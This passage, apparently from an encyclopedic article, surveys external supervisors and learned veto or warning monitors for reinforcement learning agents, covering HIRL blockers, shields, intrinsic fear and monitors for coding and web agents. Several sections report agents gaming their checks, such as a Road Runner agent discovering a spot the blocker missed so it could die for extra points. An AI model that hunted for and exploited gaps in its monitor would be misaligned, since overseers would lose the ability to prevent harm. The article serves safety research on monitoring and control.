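# External supervisors and learned veto or warning monitors for reinforcement learning agents

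## What an external supervisor is and where it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent makes errors as it learns, so the method is hard to use where one error can injure someone or destroy data. One remedy is an external supervisor, a person or system outside the agent with authority to block, replace, penalise or question its actions. People are slow and their time is expensive, so researchers also train models, called monitors, to judge the agent's actions automatically. Since 2017 researchers have tried monitors on agents that play Atari video games and, more recently, on agents built from language models.

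A veto stops a proposed action before it reaches the environment. A fallback action must then take its place, even if that only means standing still. A warning signals danger but leaves the decision to the agent or to a person.

### How the agent learns

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a new state and a number, called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent tries to maximise the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station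 for wireless users. Hovering over a crowd earns the most reward now, but when the battery is low, a detour to the charging station can earn more in the long run.

To weigh such choices, many agents use a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward that follows a state or an action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving down has a value of 1 from the bottom square, 0.9 from the middle square and 0.81 from the top square. Moving up from the top square has a value of 0 because it leads out of the upper exit.

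The agent has to learn these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard method, all estimates can start at zero. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. In Murphy's worked example, the bottom square's estimate reaches 1 in the first episode, the middle square's reaches 0.9 in the second, and the top square's reaches 0.81 in the third. Because each estimate depends on another, an error in one square can spread to its neighbours. Always taking the highest estimate also favours overestimates. Many agents have an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, whose value estimates the training algorithm uses to improve the policy.

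### Three places to intervene

Without a supervisor, the agent sends actions directly to the environment and receives states and rewards back. A supervisor can intervene in both directions. It receives the current state and the agent's proposed action, and either passes the action on or replaces it. It can also change the reward, or add something to the description of the state, before the agent learns from them.

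*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this picture as a protocol program, which takes the agent's place in the loop. The program receives a state and a reward and must return an action, and it can consult both the agent and a human adviser before doing so. The human needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so the same program works with any learning algorithm. The drawback is that the agent cannot ask the questions that would help it most, and the human cannot fit the advice to what the agent has already learned.

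Their example of changing the action is a grid with pits of lava, where the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −200 for entering lava. When the agent proposes a step into lava, the program blocks the step, reports the agent's present square as its next state, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent learns from the penalty without entering the lava, and it cannot tell from its data that a human intervened. This protocol combines two interventions, a veto and a changed reward, and a designer could use the veto alone.

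A supervisor that changes only the reward lets the action go ahead, so it can make a repeat less likely but cannot prevent the first accident. It may also change the optimal policy. Abel and colleagues recall an older result that the optimal policy stays the same if the extra reward has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any score for states and s′ is the state that follows s. Extra rewards of this form are useful for speeding up learning, but they don't suit a supervisor who thinks the original reward favours something harmful, because that supervisor needs to change the optimal policy.

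Finally, a supervisor can act on the information that the agent or a person receives. In a protocol program, the human can rewrite the state that the agent observes, for instance by highlighting some features and hiding others. A warning to the agent is a small case of this, since it adds a feature that marks the situation as dangerous. The supervisor can also send the warning to a person, together with the proposed action, to ask whether the action should go ahead. Designers can combine all of these interventions. At the extreme, a protocol program keeps the agent in a simulator until the human declares it ready for the real environment.

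In a small experiment, Abel and colleagues tested a veto in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a large penalty added for moving the paddle above a speed limit. A hand-written check, standing in for the human, blocked every action that would break the limit. After 400,000 actions, the unsupervised agent performed nearly as well as the supervised one because it had learned to avoid high speeds by itself, but its total return over the whole period was around five times worse. The veto's main benefit here was preventing damage during learning, which may be the whole concern for a real robot.

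### Pruning actions with imperfect knowledge

A supervisor can easily check for lava or speed limit violations, but more often it has only a rough estimate of how good each action is. Abel and colleagues analyze how useful such estimates are. Q\*(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They assume that the supervisor's estimate, Q_H(s, a), is within β of Q\*(s, a) for every state and action. The protocol keeps an action only if its estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state, and blocks, or "prunes", the rest.

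This protocol never prunes an optimal action. The supervisor can underestimate the optimal action's value by at most β and overestimate another action's by at most β, so the optimal action's estimate is at most 2β below the highest estimate, which is within the margin. The protocol also prunes every action whose true value is more than 4β below the optimum. A surviving action's estimate is at most 2β below the optimal action's, and each estimate can be off by at most β, so the true gap is at most 4β.

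In the top square of Murphy's corridor, moving down is worth 0.81 and moving up is worth 0. Whether the protocol always blocks the move up depends on β. If β is 0.1, the protocol is certain to prune any action worth more than 0.4 below the best, so it always blocks the move up. If β is 0.25, the supervisor might estimate 0.56 for down and 0.25 for up. These estimates differ by less than the margin of 0.5, so the agent can still move up and leave by the wrong exit.

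The result is weaker than Abel and colleagues state. Their proof limits the loss from each single action to 4β, not the loss from the agent's whole policy. These losses accumulate, so an agent that loses 4β at every step can end up 4β/(1 − γ) below the optimum, which is 40β when γ is 0.9. The assumption is also demanding, because β is the worst-case error over all states and actions, whereas the developers of a learned model usually know its average error on the situations they tested. A model that is accurate almost everywhere still has a large β if it is badly wrong in a small set of states.

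### Monitors and the things they resemble

In the lava grid, the program can store each blocked action in a table, and the human can leave once the table is complete. A table can never cover every possible camera image or long text, so Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the human's past decisions to block or allow actions. This classifier, which is a monitor in the sense used here, would take over once it passed a test on examples it was not trained on.

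Developers often train both reward models and monitors on human judgements, but they use them differently. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise the reward model's score, while a monitor checks actions that the agent chose on other grounds. The same network could do either job, and if a monitor's verdicts return to the agent as penalties, training partly adjusts the agent to satisfy the monitor too.

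The agent's own critic predicts how well an action will turn out, but it learns from the same rewards and experience as the policy. If the reward function leaves out some harm, the critic's estimates leave it out too.

Shields come from a different tradition. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts, without training examples. Engineers supply a coarse model of the environment and a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the system can avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks only actions that would leave this set of states. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield slows it down long before the edge, because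 it keeps the car out of every state from which braking would come too late.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the current version of shielding for stochastic environments. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, assuming every later action is the safest available. A pre-shield removes actions above a risk threshold before the agent chooses. If every action exceeds the threshold, it leaves only the least risky. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses, replacing the chosen action with a fallback if its risk is too high. The paper's software computes these risks automatically, but for most environments someone still has to write the symbolic model, which takes effort and expertise.

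A shield's guarantee holds only inside that model, and even there it has limits. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once some risk is acceptable, no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every policy that obeys the safety rule. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment.) Suppose a coin flip leads to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the chance of disaster may not exceed one half. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield observes one room per run and cannot tell these policies apart, so it must either block some policies that obey the rule or let through one that breaks it.

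The theorem also applies outside formal methods, because Heck and colleagues define a shield as any function from the history so far and the proposed choice to the choice that takes effect, whatever the agent's policy. A learned monitor with a veto fits that definition. It lacks the main advantage of shields from formal methods, a proof about the model, but it doesn't require anyone to write a model.

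A normative supervisor works from explicit rules about what is permitted. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes one that uses a theorem prover to filter a trained agent's options. The agent then picks the best of the compliant actions. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it would obey minus the number it would break, and passes on the least bad. The test was a "vegan" Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts although the game rewards it for doing so. Over 100 games without the supervisor, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate an average of 0.89 blue ghosts and 0.81 orange ghosts per game. With the supervisor it ate none, and its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212. Changing the rules requires no retraining, and the logic shows why an action does not comply. However, the method requires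 people to write the rules down, and monitors are of most interest where that is impossible.

### Two hard cases

Murphy notes that the actor and critic commonly share a single neural network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. If an engineer used the value output to veto actions with low estimates, the veto would block actions as a supervisor does, but it would not be external, because every update that improves the policy would also change the shared layers used to compute the veto. The policy and the veto could therefore go wrong together.

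A supervisor is external if its standard of judgement comes from somewhere other than the agent's rewards and the agent's learning does not rewrite it. A monitor that people retrain every week on fresh labels meets both conditions. A critic with its own network does come to differ from the actor. Garcin and McInroe (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separated networks specialise: the actor's tends towards information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's towards information about values and how the environment changes. But the separate critic is not external, because it still learns from the agent's rewards and shares whatever those rewards get wrong.

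The other hard case is a model that scores every action but only writes the scores to a log. It is a monitor because it scores actions, but it is not by itself a supervisor because it doesn't block, replace, penalise or question them. Its status depends on who reads the log and when. If an operator watches the log live and can halt the agent, each entry works as a warning. If developers turn the entries into penalties for the next round of training, they use the log to change the reward.

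Neufeld and colleagues also used their supervisor's log to improve its rules. In a "vegetarian" version of the game, where blue ghosts are the only ones Pac-Man must not eat, the supervised agent still ate 0.01 of them per game. From the violation reports, the researchers identified four spots in the maze where Pac-Man could end up with no compliant move. They added a rule that steers it away from those spots, and the violations stopped. A log can improve supervision this way, but only for later games.

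### Misses, false alarms and the decision threshold

A monitor can err by letting a dangerous action through (a miss, or false negative) or by flagging or blocking a safe one (a false alarm, or false positive). Hand-written rules produce misses too. In Pac-Man, for example, ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man swallows a power pellet. If a pellet and a ghost are in the same square, the ghost is not yet edible when the supervisor checks the move, so a rule against eating ghosts does not block it, and Pac-Man eats both.

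Learned monitors usually return a score, such as an estimated probability of disaster, and flag an action when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more safe ones. Reducing both missed dangerous actions and false alarms requires a better monitor.

The margin in the pruning protocol is the same kind of threshold. If the margin is m instead of 2β, every surviving action is within m + 2β of the optimum. Reducing m from 2β to zero therefore halves the worst possible surviving mistake, from 4β to 2β, but the protocol may then block the optimal action, which it is guaranteed to keep only if m is at least 2β.

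The trade-off is harder when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 9 of them while flagging 1 per cent of the safe ones. It then raises about 100 false alarms for 9 correct ones. This is very good for a monitor that only logs the actions it flags. But a monitor that vetoes them also blocks about 100 safe actions, some of which the agent's task may require.

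## Vetoes learned from human interventions

Abel and colleagues proposed a classifier that learns from a person's decisions to block actions and then replaces them. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built one in *Trial without Error*. They call their scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) and the classifier a blocker. They tested it only on Atari games, with agents far weaker than those of 2026, but researchers who train models on human interventions still cite the paper.

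Their goal was for the agent to learn its task without a single catastrophe. An action is catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly for a while, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions define the catastrophes, so nobody has to write a rule. Saunders later argued in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that people can often judge whether an action is safe more easily than they can specify the best one.

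### From human blocks to an automatic veto

HIRL begins with a person watching a new agent play a game slowed to human speed. At each step the person sees the state and the agent's proposed action. The person lets safe actions go ahead. If an action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward the safe action earned. The software stores every state and proposed action with a label, blocked or allowed. In the experiments this phase lasted about 4.5 hours, and Saunders and Sastry did the watching themselves.

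The researchers then pause the game and train the blocker on these labels. The blocker is a convolutional neural network that takes a picture of the game and the proposed action, and returns a danger score between 0 and 1. Actions that score above a threshold are blocked. Standard training doesn't especially discourage the network from missing dangerous actions, so Saunders and colleagues used the threshold to reduce misses. A designer can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent can learn the task, which gives roughly the most cautious blocker that still allows learning.

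Once the blocker predicts the person's decisions well on held-out examples, it permanently takes over from the person, replacing actions and imposing penalties as the person did. In the experiments, the game then ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, during which the agent kept learning but the blocker stayed fixed.

### Three Atari games

An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so the researchers had to define what counted as a catastrophe. They also simplified how the blocker chose substitute actions. In the full scheme it would learn to imitate the person's substitutions, but in the experiments it followed a fixed procedure for each game.

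| Game | Catastrophe | After a block | Outcome with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action goes ahead without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent must choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

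In Road Runner, the blocker could have blocked every action, so it always allowed the one with the lowest danger score. The Pong and Road Runner agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method, and the Space Invaders agent learned with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to one death in 10,000 frames, but that is still about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames. The scheme aims at zero catastrophes, so it failed in Road Runner, although it was much safer than no oversight.

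The researchers also chose catastrophes that suit the method. All three are "locally avoidable", meaning that a person can prevent them at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The catastrophes also occur from the start of play, so the overseers saw plenty of examples within a few hours.

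The blocker saved a lot of labour. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in the short conference version of *Trial without Error*, report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At 10,000 frames an hour it would take 500 hours, but the lower figure fits if the person makes one judgement for every four frames, which is how often this agent chose an action. Other games would be much harder to oversee. The 2017 paper estimates that Montezuma's Revenge, where the dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, would take at least a year. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists human intervention, alongside shields, as a way to prevent disasters during training, but one that does not scale indefinitely.

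### Why penalties alone did not work

HIRL both blocks catastrophic actions and penalises them. To test whether the blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that received only the penalties after an initial period in which a human blocked every catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the maximum total reward for an episode, so the rewards could never outweigh a catastrophe.

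The comparison agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games. The HIRL agents also improved faster and earned more reward. In Abel and colleagues' Catcher experiment, the veto mattered mainly during learning, but in Pong the agent still needed the veto after mastering the game.

The researchers investigated why. They looked at how often the HIRL agent in Pong attempted a catastrophic action, since each blocked attempt is a catastrophe that would have happened without the blocker. Even after long training it made about one attempt per hundred episodes. One possible cause was chance. An A3C policy gives each action a probability and then picks at random, so it will sometimes pick an unlikely action. Another was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned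 while it trains on other data. ("Catastrophic" here describes the loss of learning, and has nothing to do with the paddle.) To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness, the learning, or both, and measured the attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets:

| How the agent picks an action | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
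| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing only the randomness in the agent's choices increased attempts at catastrophic actions more than sixfold. Switching off learning cut them by three quarters, and they stopped entirely only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random. Continued learning was therefore the main cause. During training, the policy's probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, even though the agent had already mastered the game.

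The explanation is a cycle that an earlier paper called the Sisyphean curse. Once the agent has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no more penalties for going there. Training on other experience gradually changes the network, including its response near the bottom. Eventually the agent tries the bad action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. An advantage of a fixed evaluator, such as a blocker that no longer trains, is that it can't forget in this way.

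The evidence for this explanation is good, but it covers only Pong. The policy's probabilities swing so widely that it will look safe or dangerous depending on when the researchers freeze it, so the exact rates in the right-hand column deserve little weight. In Space Invaders, the training software cut every reward and penalty to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh the points from the rest of the game, and forgetting may not be needed to explain why that agent kept shooting its barriers.

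Another way to fight forgetting is to store safe and unsafe experiences separately so that the agent can keep training on both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look Before You Leap* and credit it with a marked drop in catastrophes, even where their version of HIRL could not block the danger in time.

### A blocker that transferred and one that failed

A blocker learns from one agent's behaviour, so it might fail with another. Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong blocker on A3C agents with different networks and settings, on a Double DQN agent, and on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

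The blocker succeeded largely because the catastrophe was simple. It only had to recognise a low paddle, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for it to learn this. Even an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone cannot change how a low paddle looks.

Road Runner was harder because the coyote chasing the player's bird can kill it in many different positions. An agent can also gain points by losing a life at the right moment. It then repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning agents find this trick, and a perfect blocker would have prevented it.

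An early version of the blocker seemed to work at first, with few deaths apart from some brief spikes. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still stopped the usual form of the trick, but the agent had found a new one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably missed these deaths because the position didn't resemble any it had learned to treat as dangerous.

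The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, the figure in the table of results. The success of such a quick repair suggests that bad labels were partly to blame, and not only the agent's unfamiliar position. But it doesn't show that the corrected blocker was robust. Some deaths still occurred, and in preliminary experiments agents had found different gaps in an even earlier version. The 2018 conference paper leaves out Road Runner, so a reader who knows only that version will get too favourable a picture of HIRL.

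### How the agent changes what the blocker sees

Developers usually test a classifier on examples like those it will meet in use. HIRL's test cannot do this because its held-back examples come from the hours when the person was watching. The agent's behaviour changes afterwards, which causes a distribution shift.

Part of the shift occurs because an agent, as it improves, reaches new levels or rooms that neither the person nor the blocker has seen. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling. In the 2020 interview, Saunders added that if some situations arise only late in training, either the person must watch throughout or the system must detect the new situations and call the person back.

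The agent's caution can also distort the data. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left. After the person blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at all three barriers. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen. Otherwise, the blocker would have learned mostly about one barrier and could have failed when the agent later moved under the others.

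The Road Runner failure is more troubling because the agent's learning favoured the blocker's mistakes. When the blocker caught an attempt to die, the agent received a penalty. When it missed one, the agent collected the extra points. Trial and error therefore pushed the agent towards whatever the blocker failed to recognise, even though the agent had no information about the blocker. A low average error rate gives little protection against this. A blocker that misses only one way of dying in a thousand performs very well on randomly chosen examples, but it is useless once the agent has settled on that one way. The same problem arises with any fixed evaluator that determines whether an agent gets a reward.

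### Later blockers

The first direct successors still imitated human blocks but aimed to get more from each hour of labelling. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) changed the agent that produces the blocker's training data. This agent first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and uses it to plan. A second agent, which learns a policy directly, later takes over and starts from the planner's successful runs.

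They tested this in Island Navigation, a small grid world in which entering the water is the catastrophe. After 1,000 steps of human labelling, the blocker trained on the planner's data made the correct decision in 89 per cent of test cases, compared with 78 per cent for a blocker trained in the older way. The gain came from fewer false alarms. Averaged over four sizes of training set, the new blocker caught 98 per cent of the dangerous actions and the older kind caught 98.5 per cent, although the paper claims an advantage for the new one on this measure too.

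The same experiment gives another reason to distrust test scores. With 1,000 steps of labelling, the planner's blocker caught every dangerous action in the test set, but the agent trained with it still entered the water 22 times, compared with 100 for the same kind of agent without a blocker. A distribution shift like the one in HIRL would explain why the blocker did worse in training than on the test set, though Prakash and colleagues did not trace the individual failures.

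Xu and colleagues addressed HIRL's restriction to catastrophes that an agent can avoid at the last moment. They trained four blockers instead of one and applied them to a predicted sequence of future steps, so that their system could intervene in time. In the same tests, HIRL without this foresight reliably prevented only last-moment catastrophes. Human labelling took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 for a simulated four-legged robot.

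### Monitors that learn alongside the agent

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a monitor, AIM, that calls the person instead of permanently replacing them. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, classifies such methods as "human-gated" if a person decides on a takeover and "robot-gated" if a learned model does. AIM starts as human-gated, as HIRL does, and then becomes robot-gated.

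AIM scores how likely the person is to intervene. It is trained on states in which the person took control and the actions the person took there. In each of these states, training pushes the score of the person's action towards −1. It pushes the score of the agent's current action towards +1 if that action differs from the person's by more than a set tolerance. A second training rule spreads high scores back to earlier states, so that AIM can trigger a handover before the agent makes a mistake. When the score passes a threshold, the person takes over and keeps control until the agent's proposed actions are close to the person's again.

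Because training always uses the agent's current actions, the monitor tracks the agent's current mistakes and requests human help less often as the agent improves. In a driving simulator and grid worlds, Cai and colleagues report a 40 per cent improvement in both human takeover cost and learning efficiency over a method that requests help mainly when the agent is uncertain. Training on current actions would also reduce the problem seen in Road Runner, where the blocker's data stayed the same while the agent changed. However, AIM's label is cruder than HIRL's. HIRL's overseer judged whether an action was catastrophic, whereas AIM measures only how far the action is from what the person did, so a harmless alternative counts as a mistake.

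*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models why a person does or doesn't intervene. HIRL's overseer sees each proposed action before it happens, which is rarely practical with a physical robot. In *MILE*'s model, the person has to guess what the robot will do, and intervenes when their own action would be better than the expected one by more than the effort of intervening. People will therefore stop a robot sooner near a glass jar than near a plastic one. If intervening takes a lot of effort, an "allowed" label may mean only that the mistake seemed too small to be worth correcting. Like HIRL, *MILE* learns from human interventions, but it uses the model to train the robot's policy and then discards it, so it doesn't produce a veto.

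Other methods train an agent to avoid interventions without any reward for the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that a simulated lunar lander can avoid being stopped for descending too fast by never landing. HIRL is less prone to this problem because its agents still learn from the game score.

Robotics researchers have also automated interventions meant to help the robot make progress rather than keep it safe. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *UniIntervene* that people supervising a robot arm spend much of their time rescuing it when it is stuck. Their monitor estimates how promising the arm's situation is, and intervenes when that estimate has stagnated or fallen over a number of steps. It does not intervene after a single low estimate, because an arm often passes through awkward positions on its way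 to success. When the monitor intervenes, a recovery policy steers the arm towards a good state saved from earlier interventions. Across five tasks, the share of steps in which people had to control the arm fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent, and the average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent.

This monitor was fixed before the arm began learning. Four months later, the same laboratory argued in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) that fixed rules stop fitting an agent as it improves, and let the monitor learn at the same time as the agent. The new monitor can leave the agent in control, guide the arm back to a demonstrated path, or run a programmed routine. The system sometimes forces the agent to act without help, because always choosing the reliable routine would produce no evidence that the agent had improved. In their tests, the human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent,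 against 18.84 per cent for the fixed version, and average success was 89.67 per cent, against 83.67 per cent.

These savings are impressive, but such a monitor cannot replace HIRL's blocker. It learns from the task reward minus a penalty for using assistance, so it is not an external supervisor, just as an agent's own critic is not. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a separate safety override.

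### Predicting interventions in language-model agents

Work on agents that browse the web again uses HIRL's original kind of label, which marks whether a human intervened on each proposed action. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with such an agent over 400 task runs. They trained language models to predict interventions from the web page, the history and the proposed action. When the model predicts an intervention, the agent asks the user instead of having its action blocked.

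Interventions were difficult to predict, and the best trained model had an F1 score of only 0.30. F1 combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of real interventions that the model predicted, and a perfect model scores 1. The best of three commercial models, all released by 2025, scored 0.29 without training on these data, but the difference means little because the test set had only about 37 interventions. A rule that never predicts an intervention would match the trained model's overall accuracy of 85.3 per cent, because users let most actions pass.

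One reason for the difficulty is that these users did not share the same idea of catastrophe. They stepped in to correct errors, but also to express preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, or to get past a page the agent could not handle. How often they intervened ranged from hardly ever to constantly. Sixteen people who tried an agent with the trained predictor rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original group had rated the agent without it. This is encouraging, but the two sets of ratings came from different sessions and mostly from different people.

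Coding agents raise the same problem of when to interrupt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Kravchenko and colleagues' system Hedwig, which learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. It can adapt as a developer's preferences change between tasks and over time.

Automatic vetoes are also in everyday use. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, on several plans, a classifier would check the coding agent's actions by default instead of prompting the user. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It fills the same role as HIRL's blocker, whatever data Anthropic trained it on. However, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, an agent that cannot make progress returns to asking the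 user for approval, whereas in HIRL repeated attempts at a forbidden action brought only more penalties, without alerting a person.

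## Warnings, questions and vetoes compared

When HIRL's blocker intervenes, it always vetoes the action, whereas Claude Code's classifier can hand the decision back to the user. Researchers call several intermediate designs "warnings", but these work so differently that a result for one may not hold for another.

A monitor can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward or add its danger score to what the agent observes. It can also sound an alarm while the agent carries on, which helps only if somebody reacts in time, or pause the task and ask a person whether to proceed. Of these options, only pausing to ask holds back the action under review.

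Adding the score to the agent's observations is easy, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn by trial and error what the score means, and it will use the score for whatever earns reward. In Road Runner, where dying at the right time earned extra points, an accurate danger score could have helped the agent find places to die. A language-model agent can read a warning in words and may act on it without further training. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors of this kind. TS-Guard gives the agent feedback on unsafe tool calls, and SafePred predicts an action's outcome so that the agent can plan again.

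### Intrinsic fear: a warning as a penalty

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) named the Sisyphean curse and proposed a remedy for it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, which first circulated in 2016. They train a second network, the fear model, alongside a Q-learning agent. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the software stores the last few states before it as dangerous (the number of these states is the fear radius) and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and learns to give each state a score F between 0 and 1. The software keeps the dangerous states, so the fear model continues to train on them long after the agent has stopped visiting them.

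The score then enters the agent's learning target. The usual Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where a′ is an action available in the next state s′, and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. In Murphy's corridor, the target for moving down from the top square is 0.81. If the middle square had a fear score of 0.5 and λ were 0.5, the target would fall to 0.56.

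The method needs only a way to recognise a catastrophe afterwards, so nobody has to watch the agent and label its actions. However, the agent must experience real catastrophes before the fear model can learn anything, whereas HIRL's blocker learned from catastrophes that a person had prevented.

The penalty can change which policy is optimal, but Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this can lose. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the original optimal policy is in a dangerous state at most a fraction ε of the time. Its penalties then average at most λε per step. The best policy under the penalties must do at least as well after penalties, so it loses at most λε per step of the original reward. The bound doesn't limit the number of catastrophes, and it is uninformative when λ is large. In one experiment λ was 40, so the bound is informative only if the original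 optimal policy spends less than a fortieth of its time in dangerous states.

That experiment used a toy game in which a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies by stepping over the edge. An ordinary agent soon learned to avoid the edge, but kept forgetting and falling off. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes to the ordinary agent more often did not help, which is a little surprising because Xu and colleagues report success with separate stores of safe and unsafe experience.

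The fear radius is how many moves before a catastrophe the fear model starts to give warning. It mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The unsuccessful runs used a radius of five, so the warning came only when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead.

Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari games tested. It also reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it was sacrificing lives for points. A penalty allows this when the reward is large enough to outweigh it.

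### SMARLA: an alarm without an override

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that predicts violations but does not intervene in the agent's actions. The monitor uses only the agent's Q-values, which estimate the value of each available action. It groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups the agent has visited in the episode. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this record to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for this probability reaches 50 per cent.

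Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 episodes of each of three simulated tasks:

| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average share of the episode left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | The cart moves too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Mountain-Car | The car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Highway Driving | The car hits another vehicle | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

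The episodes ran to their natural end even after an alarm, so the researchers could check every prediction. When a monitor with a veto blocks an action, nobody learns whether that action would have ended in disaster. But the test does not show whether anyone could have prevented the violations. In Highway Driving, the alarm came about three time steps before the collision on average, and sometimes only one. More than half of the alarms in that task were false.

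Using Q-values makes the monitor lightweight and easy to attach to different agents, but it also makes the monitor depend on the agent's value estimates. If the agent assigns the same Q-values to a safe state and a dangerous one, the monitor cannot distinguish them. In all three tasks, violations reduced the agent's reward, either directly or by ending the episode early, so its Q-values would tend to reflect the danger. The monitor might do much worse on harms that don't affect the reward.

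### When to veto and when to ask

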